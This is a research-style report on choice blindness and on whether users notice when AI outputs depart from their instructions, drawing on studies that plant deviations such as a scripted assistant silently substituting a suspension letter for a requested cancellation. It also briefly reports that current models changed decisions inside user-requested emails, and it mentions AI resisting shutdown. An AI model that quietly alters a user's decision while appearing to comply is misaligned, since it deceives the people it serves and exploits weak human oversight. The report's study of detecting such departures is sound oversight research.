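# Measuring whether users notice when an AI output departs from their instructions

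## Choice blindness and what it has to do with approving AI work

Choice blindness is the failure to object when given an outcome one did not choose, presented as one's own choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) named the effect in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, which reports an experiment in which people picked one of two photographs and received the other. Most then explained why they had picked the one they received. Researchers can use the same design to study work with AI systems, where a person gives an instruction and then accepts or rejects the result.

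Suppose the treasurer of a housing association has three pages of notes about a failing boiler. She asks an AI assistant to turn them into a one-page proposal to the board, recommending that the association repair it this winter. The assistant's draft is tidy and gets the costs right, but it recommends replacing the boiler. She reads it, corrects the spelling of a name and forwards it to the board.

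The treasurer is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the AI acts and whose instruction it should carry out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses the word more broadly, to cover Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its Claude models, and the end users. In this report, the principal is usually the user. The treasurer's request, as she typed it, is the *stated instruction*. She gave her *sign-off* when she forwarded the page; the term covers any act of approving, sending or accepting an AI output.

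*Intent alignment* is harder to establish. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano used the narrower name "intent alignment" for this property in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motives, not competence. In his example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because it believed the person wanted apples. The boiler proposal alone therefore doesn't show that the treasurer's assistant was misaligned, since it may have misread her notes, and her sign-off doesn't show that it was aligned.

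Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thought "what H wants" was even more problematic. The second problem makes measurement difficult because nobody can directly compare an output with what a person wants. The stated instruction has to stand in for what the person wants, and the two can differ.

### Why approval counts as evidence

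Much of the case for building AI systems around their users' intentions assumes that a user can look at a result and tell whether it is right. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a training method based on this assumption. A second model, called the reward model, learns what the user intends from their feedback on the AI system's behaviour, and the system then trains to earn a high score from the reward model. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. If so, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. The paper allowed for exceptions, such as questions answered with only a yes or no, and suggested that other AI agents help with evaluation in domains too complex for a person to judge directly.

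Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, argued that developers of artificial general intelligence should make it follow instructions, because then nobody has to specify human values precisely before switching it on. The person instructing it can ask how it would interpret a command, tell it to check before doing anything consequential, and correct it when its answers look wrong. Herd's model is a good employee who, when first asked for a set of reports, confirms which reports they will be, where the information will come from and when the work will be done. The system can check its understanding this way because it is following one person's intentions rather than the values of humanity.

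Herd has since become less confident. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) he judged the approach harder than he had first thought, though still probably easier than full value alignment, and set out four problems with it:

- an AI bent on its current task may resist shutdown or a change of goal;
- it may be unclear who the principals are, and outsiders may jailbreak the system;
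- many people may come to control powerful systems;
- instruction-following may mix unpredictably with other training targets.

The only kind of human unreliability on that list is giving foolish or malicious instructions. The list omits the principal who gives a sensible instruction and then approves something else.

That omission matters because both arguments need the principal to recognise a departure when it is in front of her. The assumption about evaluation concerns only whether she could recognise it. The boiler proposal would pass that test easily, since one sentence contains the recommendation and anyone who has read the instruction can tell that the sentence is wrong. Whether she does recognise it when she reads and sends the proposal as she ordinarily would is an empirical question, even though the task is easy. The choice-blindness experiments are relevant here because they used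 differences that people could easily see once they knew to look.

### The face-choice experiment of 2005

Johansson, Hall and two colleagues told 120 participants that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. Each participant saw fifteen pairs of greyscale photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. Some participants had two seconds to decide, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. For some pairs, the experimenter also asked why they had chosen that face.

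For the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs. Behind each visible photograph he had hidden a card showing the other face. Once the participant had pointed to their choice, he laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. No face was visible for about two seconds. The participant then picked up the card, looked at the face they had just rejected, and was asked why they had chosen it. Participants were asked the same question after three pairs without a swap, so that the researchers could compare the answers.

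The researchers excluded two participants who saw through a clumsily performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants gave some sign of noticing on 46 of them, or 13%. The researchers used a generous standard, accepting a remark that the faces had changed places or that something had gone wrong with the choice. This 13% is the rate of *concurrent detection*, meaning noticing that people report while the thing is still in front of them. In a long interview afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and finally explained the trick in full, which added some *retrospective detection*. Even with those cases included, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps.

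Similar faces, limited time and failure to look do not explain much of this. The researchers used both similar and dissimilar pairs of faces, and the detection rate did not differ between them. Unlimited time helped, but even with dissimilar faces, participants who had it caught no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot. In an earlier computer version with male faces, an eye-tracker confirmed that the eighteen participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, and the total detection rate was 37%.

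Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations equal to the rest in emotional engagement, detail and confidence. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the wrong face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. Psychologists call this confabulation. A few gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so some trace of their choice had survived the swap. This is a problem for anyone who relies on approval, because people who had not received what they chose explained why the outcome was right with as much detail and confidence as people who had.

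People also overestimated their ability to notice the swaps. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described it as a hypothetical experiment to everyone who had voiced no suspicion, and asked whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would. Given this result, a principal's assurance that she would have caught a departure is weak evidence that she would have.

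The researchers had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the session had been framed as a detection task, so the 13% applies only to people with no reason for suspicion. Researchers also dispute how many of the participants who said nothing had failed to notice, since Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) found in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* that about a tenth of the adolescents reported a swap at the time and more than half did so afterwards.

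### The moral survey of 2012

The effect extends beyond faces. *Choice Blindness* (2006), Petter Johansson's doctoral thesis, includes an experiment on the taste and smell of two consumer goods in which participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. But a snap judgement about a face or a flavour is very different from a written instruction, because it involves no words and people have little at stake in it. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) uses a survey of moral opinions, which is much closer to a written instruction.

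The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with twelve statements on two pages. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated abstract moral principles. The others rated statements about concrete issues then in the Swedish news, such as the claim that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

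Some of the statements on the first page were on a paper slip, lightly glued over a printed set that said the opposite. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second one, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. When the participant turned back, the same marks were beside reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now had a form recording strong agreement that it should be permitted to.

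The experimenter then asked the participant to read three of the statements aloud, two of which had been reversed, and to explain the ratings. To rule out a misunderstanding of the scale, he summed up each position as a question, asking, for example, whether the participant did agree that the state should be allowed to do what the statement described. Participants could not have skimmed past the changes, because they had just read the altered sentences aloud.

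Even so, 69% of the participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. The 13% from the face experiment is the share of swaps that participants caught, so it is more comparable to the share of reversals that participants corrected on the spot, which was about a third for the abstract principles and close to half for the current issues. People did better with sentences than with faces but still let most of the reversals through.

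Besides missing reversals, 53% of the participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their stated view at least once, according to raters who judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings. Indifference does not explain this well, because the researchers excluded neutral ratings and the undetected reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants were more likely to detect reversals of stronger ratings, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals when they had marked the end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at detecting reversals. Politically active participants detected more of them among the current issues, which suggests that involvement with a particular issue helps people notice changes even though general conviction does not.

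Almost none of the participants suspected the clipboard. Those who noticed a mismatch assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

### From choices to instructions

In AI work, the user's instruction corresponds to the choice in this design, the output's departure from that instruction corresponds to the swap, and the user's approval corresponds to the justification.

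| Step | Johansson and colleagues | Hall and colleagues | AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Participant points to a face | Participant rates a statement | Principal writes an instruction |
| Change | Experimenter hands over the other face | A glued slip comes away and exposes the opposite statement | Experimenter plants a departure in the output |
| Response | Participant gives reasons for the choice | Participant reads the statement out and explains the rating | Principal signs off or objects |
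| Noticing | Any sign that the choice has gone wrong | A corrected rating, or a suspected misreading | An objection that the output departs from the instruction |
| Comparison | Three unswapped pairs | One unaltered statement | An output that carries out the instruction |

A *planted deviation* is a departure from the instructions that the experimenter inserts on purpose, and a *faithful output* is one that carries out the recorded instruction. The *detection rate* is the share of planted deviations that principals notice, under a stated criterion for noticing. Faithful outputs are necessary because principals can also object to an output by mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected outcomes they wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached those outcomes through an incorrect action.

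In the Lund experiments, what participants said showed whether they were defending their original choice or its replacement. A user who approves AI work by clicking "send" gives no such evidence. An experimenter can get some of it by asking her to explain how the output meets her request, but this may make her read the output more carefully than she otherwise would.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the closest AI equivalent of a choice blindness experiment, in which a person chooses between two AI responses and is then shown the rejected one as her own pick. Giving an AI an instruction differs from this in several ways. Some raise the detection rate and others lower it, so none of the percentages above can be used to estimate what users of AI systems miss.

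The treasurer's instruction stays on her screen, and she can scroll up to check it. In both Lund experiments the record of the original commitment disappeared, under a sleeve or onto the back of a clipboard, so participants could compare what they now saw only with their memory. Being able to check the instruction should raise detection, though only among people who do scroll up, and it makes forgetting a much weaker explanation for whatever they miss.

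On the other hand, the proposal is new to the treasurer. Participants in the face experiment had seen both photographs moments before, so they could compare the wrong card with a fresh memory of the right one. The treasurer has no memory of a correct proposal, because nobody wrote one. She has to work out from her request what the proposal should contain and compare the page with that, while also checking the costs and considering how the board will react to the tone.

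Instructions also leave more room for interpretation than a choice between two faces, where any face but the chosen one is wrong. Thousands of different pages would satisfy the treasurer's request, so an experimenter who merely reorders the paragraphs hasn't created a departure for her to notice. A recommendation to replace the boiler plainly contradicts her request. But she may see a recommendation to repair it now and replace it in two years as a fair reading of what she asked for, and if she approves it for that reason, she has consented to it rather than failed to notice a change. Unlike a photograph, a proposal also contains arguments, and she may sign off because they persuaded her.

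Finally, users know that AI systems make mistakes. Unlike the people in the park, who blamed their own reading, the treasurer can blame the software without embarrassment, which should make it easier to speak up. It is less certain whether knowing that AI makes mistakes keeps her alert. Johansson and colleagues built their task to resemble situations in which nothing suggests a need for close monitoring, and a principal whose last fifty outputs were fine is in much the same position.

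## Two experiments with AI outputs: swapped preferences and a substituted letter

Two experiments from 2026 are closer to the treasurer's situation than the experiments with the faces and the clipboard, because participants approved text they believed an AI assistant had written. In the human experiment of *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu let participants choose the better of two responses and then gave them the other one to defend. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had participants request a letter from an assistant, which in one condition delivered a different letter. Most people in both experiments let the change through, but the two groups had different opportunities to notice it and different reasons to let it pass.

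### Choosing between two AI responses

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find and pay participants. The job looked like routine annotation for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of AI responses. Wu selected 300 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection, with responses of 50 to 500 characters, a paragraph at most.

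Each participant judged 20 pairs of responses. For each pair, they read the conversation so far, saw the two responses side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better. In half of the trials, a new page appeared 0.8 seconds later with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and a box for explaining the choice. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one the participant had just rejected. The page didn't label the response as A or B or show the other response, so participants could catch the swap only by remembering what they had read.

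Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped pages, or 9%. This counts only explanations in which they explicitly said they had not picked the response, not those in which they only complained that it was poor. Johansson and colleagues accepted much vaguer signs in the face experiment, where the rate was 13%. The lower rate here may come from the stricter criterion, so it is weak evidence that people notice less with text than with faces.

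Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps, so the other 11 made all 18 objections. If each swap had independently had a 9% chance of drawing an objection, about 34 people would have missed all four, so some participants were somewhat more likely to notice than others. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, from 5.8% to 13.8%, is what the usual formula gives for 200 independent trials. Because each person contributed four trials, the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

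The explanations themselves are more informative than the 9%. Raters sorted all 200 by the response that their content matched:

| Content of the explanation | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that fit the response the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response contained |
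| Reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 | 21% | Praise for a clear list of steps that only the swapped response contained |
| Praise too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 explanations that fit the swapped response are the clearest parallel to the confabulations in the Lund experiments. One participant was asked to compare answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and chose a response about the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The justification page instead showed a muddled response in which Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate and cited the claim about brightness.

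But more participants wrote reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen. Wu takes these 69 explanations as a sign of implicit detection, in which memory of the original response shaped what people wrote even though they reported no swap. Some participants could also have had a reason in mind already when the page appeared, less than a second after their click, and may have typed it without reading the response above the box. That would differ from the face experiment, in which participants did look at the wrong card.

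Some participants who said nothing may still have noticed the swap, which is called *covert detection*. Wu considers this immaterial for training data because an annotation platform records only the label, not what the annotator thought. That seems right for the data, but covert detection matters more to a designer who wants to raise the detection rate. A better way to object would help people who notice and stay silent, but not people who never read the page.

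Two AI models checked each explanation for an explicit objection and agreed every time, which isn't surprising for so simple a test. Matching the explanations' content to the responses took more judgement. Four models made the first pass, followed by a manual check. Three more models then audited the explanations classed as fitting the swapped response and moved 13 of them to another category. Only 42 remained in that group, so its size depends a good deal on how the raters judged borderline cases. Wu acknowledges that human raters should check a sample.

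Questions at the end of the session revealed more awareness. In all, 40% of participants showed some sign of having noticed, either during the task or afterwards. Nine people described the manipulation in the final questionnaire though they had not objected to any of their four swaps. They would count as retrospective detections but as misses for concurrent detection. In ordinary annotation work, nobody would have asked them afterwards.

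Several features of the task make it a poor guide to how people check work they asked for. The participants had no stake in the conversations, which were between strangers and an assistant, and many may have had only a weak preference. They agreed with the dataset's original labels on 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who finds two responses about equally good loses little by defending the one they didn't choose. Participants who suspected a glitch on the page also had little to gain by reporting it.

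Most importantly, these participants chose between two finished texts and never told anyone what to write. Wu also cautions that real annotators usually don't have to justify their choices, and that writing a justification could make people read more closely or just pressure them to come up with a reason. Wu adds that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen.

### Ordering one letter and receiving another

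Yang's participants did give an instruction. The experiment concerned assistants that form a picture of a user over many exchanges and still act on it when the user changes course. In an earlier part of the same work, current models had done this, sometimes by writing the email a user asked for but changing the decision in it. Yang wanted to know what users would do with such outputs.

In July 2026, 360 adults in the United States who had used AI chat tools played someone managing a $10,000 investment in a startup. They chose and ranked their three strongest reasons for supporting the startup, worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to six potential investors, and sent the letter. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All 360 participants then selected full withdrawal, signed a statement explaining the change, and told the assistant to prepare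 a letter cancelling the investment. Yang had scripted all of the assistant's replies instead of using a live model.

The assistant's next reply depended on which of six conditions the participant was in. In one, it simply drafted the cancellation. In another, it wrote a letter that kept the investment pending, without indicating that this differed from the participant's request. In the other four, before drafting anything, the assistant either questioned the decision in some way or asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view. The counts below for those four conditions are calculated from the percentages Yang gives.

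| Assistant's reply to the cancellation request | People | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted the cancellation | 60 | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's own top reason | 62 | 29 | 0 | 33 |
| Reopened the decision without citing the earlier exchanges | 60 | 33 | 0 | 27 |
| Offered its view and asked whether to give it | 61 | 37 | 0 | 24 |
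| Openly resisted, citing the earlier exchanges | 57 | 34 | 0 | 23 |
| Presented an unmarked suspension letter | 60 | 7 | 45 | 8 |

When the assistant argued, many participants sent nothing, but those who did send a letter sent the one they had asked for. When it substituted a suspension letter without saying so, 52 of 60 participants sent a letter, compared with 53 of 60 when it simply complied, but 45 of those 52 sent the wrong one. Measuring only task completion would have shown almost no difference between substitution and compliance.

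### What the send, revise and hold options can reveal

Participants could approve and send the letter, request changes, or hold it, but they could not edit it themselves. A request for changes led to a single round of revision. In the substitution condition, if participants asked for a change of substance, that the letter announce the exit instead of keeping the commitment pending, the assistant returned a proper cancellation. If they asked about tone or wording, it returned a tighter letter that still suspended the investment.

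The seven cancellations in that condition (11.7% of participants) are fairly good evidence of noticing, because participants could get a cancellation letter only by asking for that change of substance. The eight people who sent nothing are harder to interpret. Some may have held the letter because they saw it was wrong, perhaps after using their one revision on the tone. But seven people also sent nothing under plain compliance, when the letter was exactly what they had asked for, so most of the eight may have had other reasons. Even if all eight had noticed, only 15 of the 60 participants would have blocked or corrected the departure.

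Some of the other 45 may also have noticed the change. Yang asked participants about their final intention only after they had acted, and 34 of the 45 then named suspension. They may have overlooked the change, accepted it when they read it, or come to agree with it after sending the letter. The 75% is therefore the share of participants who sent a letter that departed from their instructions, and it equals the share who failed to notice only if none of them saw the difference and approved of it.

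Participants also rated, on seven-point scales, how far the assistant had questioned their decision and how far it had tried to change their mind. Those who received the suspension letter evidently experienced the substitution as ordinary help. Their average ratings were 2.57 for questioning and 2.37 for persuasion, against 2.52 and 2.57 from those who received the cancellation they had asked for. In the other four conditions, averages ranged from 4.02 to 5.00 for questioning and from 3.90 to 4.60 for persuasion.

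Those ratings are weaker evidence about noticing because neither scale measured whether participants thought the letter matched the request. A person could see that it didn't, attribute the mismatch to a misunderstanding, and truthfully answer that the assistant had not questioned anything. Participants' confidence in their decision doesn't show whether they noticed either. It was lowest in the substitution condition, at 68.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the differences among the six conditions were small enough to be due to chance.

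### The excluded participants

Yang analysed 360 of 485 completed sessions. The 125 excluded sessions came from a period on 20 and 21 July when the study platform had capacity problems and people finished unusually fast, so they may not have read the exchanges properly. Excluding a quarter of a sample after collecting it deserves some suspicion. Yang had preregistered the experiment, including its six conditions and the rules for excluding individual participants, but added the rule for this period later, in a timestamped amendment recorded before recruitment resumed.

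The details of the exclusion are mostly reassuring. The rule removed everyone whose session began between the start of the unusual influx and the time Yang paused recruitment, regardless of what they had done. This excluded 20 to 22 people from each condition. Yang also reran the analysis with all 485 participants. In the substitution condition, 87.5% then sent a letter and 11.2% sent a cancellation, compared with 86.7% and 11.7% in the main analysis. The percentages from the rerun fit a group of 80, of whom 61 (76%) sent the suspension letter.

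Adding back the participants who rushed through barely changed the figures, so the exclusions did not produce the result. Only about 20 of these participants were in this condition, too few to say whether hurried readers miss the substitution more often.

The bigger limits are in the scenario. Participants could not lose any of the $10,000, and they spent a median of 16 minutes on the whole session. They had also just chosen reasons for backing the startup and recommended it to others, so a letter that kept the investment going may have suited many of them better than a letter with some other error. Yang chose this substitution deliberately, to study what happens when an assistant sticks to a user's earlier position. Participants might have reacted very differently to a letter that doubled the investment or went to the wrong person.

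### How the two tests differ

Wu replaced an entire response with another answer to the same question. The two answers could differ in wording, details and quality, so participants had many possible cues, though none necessarily mattered to them. Yang gave participants the letter they had requested to the startup, but changed the decision in it. The boiler proposal is much closer to Yang's experiment.

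Wu's participants also had to remember much more than Yang's. On the justification page, they could study the swapped response for as long as they liked, but had to compare it with a paragraph they had perhaps read only once and could no longer see. Yang's participants could see the whole letter in the chat and needed to remember only that they were cancelling. They had chosen to cancel, signed a statement about it and then asked for it. Forgetting is a plausible reason for missing a swapped paragraph, but it is hard to believe that many people forgot within minutes that they wanted to cancel.

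Participants who wanted to object in Wu's experiment had to volunteer that the page was wrong about their own choice, in a box meant for something else. Yang's participants had a button for requesting changes, which they could use without accusing anyone of a mistake. Using the button also got them the right letter, whereas reporting a swap to Wu corrected nothing. These differences should have made objecting easier for Yang's participants. However, Yang's sending figures include only objections that led to a changed letter, so they leave out anyone who noticed the substitution but decided that suspension would do.

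People objected to 9% of swapped responses, and 11.7% of those with a suspension letter got it corrected and sent the correction. These figures are close to the 13% from the face experiment, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because each figure counts something different. Together they are weak evidence that people catch about one departure in ten.

### Planted errors in code and plans

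*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding experiment that does not fit the apparent pattern. In it, 36 people used an AI agent to write six short Python functions, each with a written brief that they could reopen at any time. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions had explained that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

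Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. Access to the brief may have helped, but this study differs from those with the swapped responses and the letter in too many other ways to attribute the higher rate to the brief. Participants fixed the defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another, even though one research team designed all the defects for the same study, with the same agent and the same kind of participant.

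Skill explains part of the variation between people, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A low score on such a task can therefore mean that someone could not recognise the problem, which is unlikely with the boiler proposal. The participants were also checking code against the researchers' requirements, not their own instructions.

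What participants had just experienced also affected whether they fixed a defect. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. This second comparison involves very few people, and the two groups' tasks were not all the same, so it only hints that alertness fades quickly.

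In 34 of the 43 tasks in which a silent defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence barely fell in the second round, even though they had already seen results from the first. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The difference overstates how much longer they spent checking, because some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

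Other recent experiments put errors in AI work but tell people to look for problems. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people AI drafts for five writing tasks, along with the plan each draft followed. Three of the plans contained a mistake: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. Participants rated how ready the work was and wrote feedback, and they could earn a bonus for good comments. Asking them to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan reduced their reliance on faulty output the most, without adding to their mental load.

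In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a technology company imagined that they had given an agent some tasks, then judged whether each of its answers was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. This is a sensible way to compare review tools, but it alerts people to possible errors, and the treasurer had no such warning.

### Why neither experiment gives a general detection rate

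A detection rate for AI work in general would be an average over the departures that occur, the people who review the work and the conditions in which they read it. Yang tested one letter. Recruiting 6,000 people for that condition would show very precisely how many send that suspension letter, but not how many would send one with the wrong date or sum. Wu used a wide variety of texts, but nobody had instructed an assistant to produce them, so a swapped response could not depart from an instruction. The range from 8% to 75% in the coding experiment suggests how much such figures can vary when only the task and its defect change.

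It is also unclear whether people would notice more or fewer changes in real work. Someone with $10,000 of their own at risk would presumably read the letter more carefully than a person earning $3 for the session, but they might also be reading it late in the day and in a hurry. Both studies tested paid volunteers on a single occasion, so neither followed people as they got used to an assistant.

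Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The most useful replication would keep Yang's send, revise and hold options but replace the suspension with several other departures, including some that participants have no reason to welcome. If people still sent most of those letters, acceptance of the new decision would be a much less likely explanation for the 45.

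## Recording the instruction and separating a missed departure from a change of mind

The 45 people who sent Yang's suspension letter may have overlooked the change, or they may have read it and agreed. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know what each person wanted before the output appeared and what they want after approving it. Recording the earlier preference mostly requires care, but the later one is harder to trust because approving the wrong thing can change both what people want and what they remember wanting.

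### Turning an instruction into a standard

The participant should type the instruction herself, and the experimenter should save her exact words. If someone else summarises it, a mismatch with the output may come from the summary.

The next job is to break the instruction into requirements that a reader can check. Researchers who score AI models on following instructions already have rules for this. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which turns conversations about code into tests, calls for simple yes-or-no questions that each cover one condition, and labels every question as coming from the original instruction or from later feedback. The treasurer's request yields four:

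- Is the document a proposal to the board?
- Does it fit on one page?
- Does it recommend repairing the boiler?
- Does it schedule the repair for this winter?

Checking whether the costs match the treasurer's notes would add a fifth requirement, one she would surely want but didn't write. The guidelines in *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a test of coding agents over several turns, treat an invented requirement as grounds for revising a checklist, along with a missing core requirement, an inaccurate paraphrase, wording too vague or contradictory to verify, and a requirement that a later message has replaced. If the treasurer adds halfway through that two pages are fine, a two-page proposal no longer departs from her instruction.

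The treasurer is the right person to decide which requirements she left unwritten. Before she sees any output, she should confirm the list of requirements, add anything missing and rank them by importance. Ranking is the step where this timing matters most, because someone who has just approved a proposal with the wrong recommendation has a motive to call the recommendation minor.

However, a person who has just put "repair" at the top of a list has rehearsed it and will probably look for it, so people may catch more departures in the experiment than they would in ordinary work. The experimenter can put an unrelated task between the ranking and the output, and can let a randomly chosen group skip the ranking. If that group catches fewer departures, the difference estimates how much the ranking increased detection.

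Independent readers should then judge whether sample outputs meet each requirement, without knowing which outputs are meant to depart from it. If they disagree, the requirement can't be used as a standard. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, found ambiguities in their statements after using them in an experiment. They showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping, asked them to mark their agreement with statements about it, and secretly altered three of each person's answers. One statement was that the older man "jumps into the car and drives away". A participant asked to explain an altered answer might say they had meant only that he jumps in, not that he drives. The researchers left this statement and another ambiguous one out of their main analysis of later memory.

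A user can reinterpret her own instruction just as flexibly if she asked for something "soon" or "fairly short". Dropping such requirements before the experiment makes the results easier to interpret, but the detection rate then applies only to requirements that outsiders read the same way. Assistants and users may diverge most often on the vague requests that were dropped.

### Assigned tasks and the user's own tasks

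An assigned task gives every participant the same instruction and lets the experimenter prepare and check the faithful and departing outputs in advance, but participants may not care much about the instruction. All of Yang's participants cancelled the investment because the scenario led them to, and many named suspension at the end even when the assistant had done as they asked.

How committed people are to an answer or instruction probably affects whether they notice a change to it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 participants rate twelve political statements on a tablet and then go over four of the answers with an experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected 48% of the moved answers. Their confidence in the original answer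 averaged 70 out of 100 when they corrected the change and 56 when they accepted it, and they were most likely to correct views that were both extreme and confidently held. If instructions work like opinions, people will miss more departures from an instruction they were assigned than from one they care about.

Users have that motivation when they work on their own tasks, but the experiment becomes much harder to control. The experimenter has to write a departing output for each person, perhaps within minutes, and some departures will be more obvious than others. Users also know things they never put in the instruction, so the treasurer might reject a proposal that follows her instruction because she remembers that the chairman dislikes the contractor.

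A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same task but let participants make the decision. The experimenter could describe the boiler and the costs, ask each participant whether to repair or replace it, and have them write the instruction for the proposal they want. Two prepared proposals would then be enough, because the one that follows one group's instructions departs from the other's. Comparing the groups will show whether one proposal is more persuasive. Strandberg and colleagues used a similar arrangement, with fixed statements but participants' own opinions.

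### Four reasons for approving a departing output

A user who approves an output that departs from her instruction may have missed the departure, forgotten what she asked for, noticed the departure and not cared, or come to prefer it. Each reason should produce a different pattern across three measures: how well she recalls the instruction, how important she considered the requirement beforehand, and which version she picks when asked to choose again between the faithful and departing ones.

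| Reason for approval | Recall of the instruction | Importance rated beforehand | Renewed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did not see the departure | Correct | Usually high | Faithful version |
| She had forgotten the instruction | Wrong or missing | Any | Either version |
| She saw it and did not care | Correct | Low | No clear preference |
| She now prefers the departure | Correct | Any | Departing version |

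A user can fit two of these patterns at once, for example if she missed a departure because she didn't care enough to look. It helps to ask her what the output recommended while the page is out of sight. If the treasurer answers "repair", she probably never took in the sentence about replacement, although she could also be remembering her own request.

Forgetting is the easiest of the four to test, and the evidence suggests that it explains little. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found twenty faces, from 1 to 10. For three of the faces, each participant then saw a rating three points away from the one they had given. Participants objected to 107 of the 264 altered ratings (40.5%). The paper's abstract mistakenly gives roughly this figure as the share they missed.

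After a short interval, the researchers disclosed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals. Participants recalled about 46% exactly, whether or not the rating had been altered, and gave the false rating in fewer than 3% of the altered cases. They remembered 52.3% of the originals when they had caught the alteration and 42.7% when they had missed it. This difference could be due to chance, though a modest effect of memory is still possible. Participants also knew by then that some ratings had been altered, so even when they could recall the original rating, they may not have had it in mind when they accepted the false one.

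A study that asks people to choose again needs a comparison group, because people are inconsistent even when nobody has tricked them. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces and then rate each face separately. Participants rated the rejected face above the chosen one in 14.6% of pairs without a swap and 23.8% of pairs with one, a difference that could have been due to chance. An experimenter who looked only at the swapped pairs would have counted all of the 23.8% as changes of mind caused by the swap.

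*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* reviews a related problem with ratings taken before and after a choice. A single rating is a noisy measure of what someone likes, and the choice gives further information about it. A later rating can therefore move toward the choice even if choosing did not change the preference. Participants who received a faithful output should also choose again, so that the experimenter can see how many switch without having approved a departure.

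Users' written comments on the output can also help separate a missed departure from a change of mind. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports a content analysis of responses from participants who had not detected a swap. Of these responses, 20% implied a significant change of preference, while 62% stuck to the initial preference. A user who approves the boiler proposal and then tells a colleague that the repair is going ahead has not changed her mind.

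### Final stated intent in Yang's experiment

The intentions that Yang's participants stated after acting on the letter support two very different estimates of how many missed the substitution.

The cautious estimate counts the 11 of 60 people (18%) who sent a letter that kept the investment pending and then said they wanted to cancel it. The simplest explanation is that they missed the difference, since agreement with the letter would poorly explain their answer. The generous estimate counts all 45 people who sent the letter (75%). It assumes that the other 34, who then said they wanted suspension, had misread the letter and decided on suspension only after sending it.

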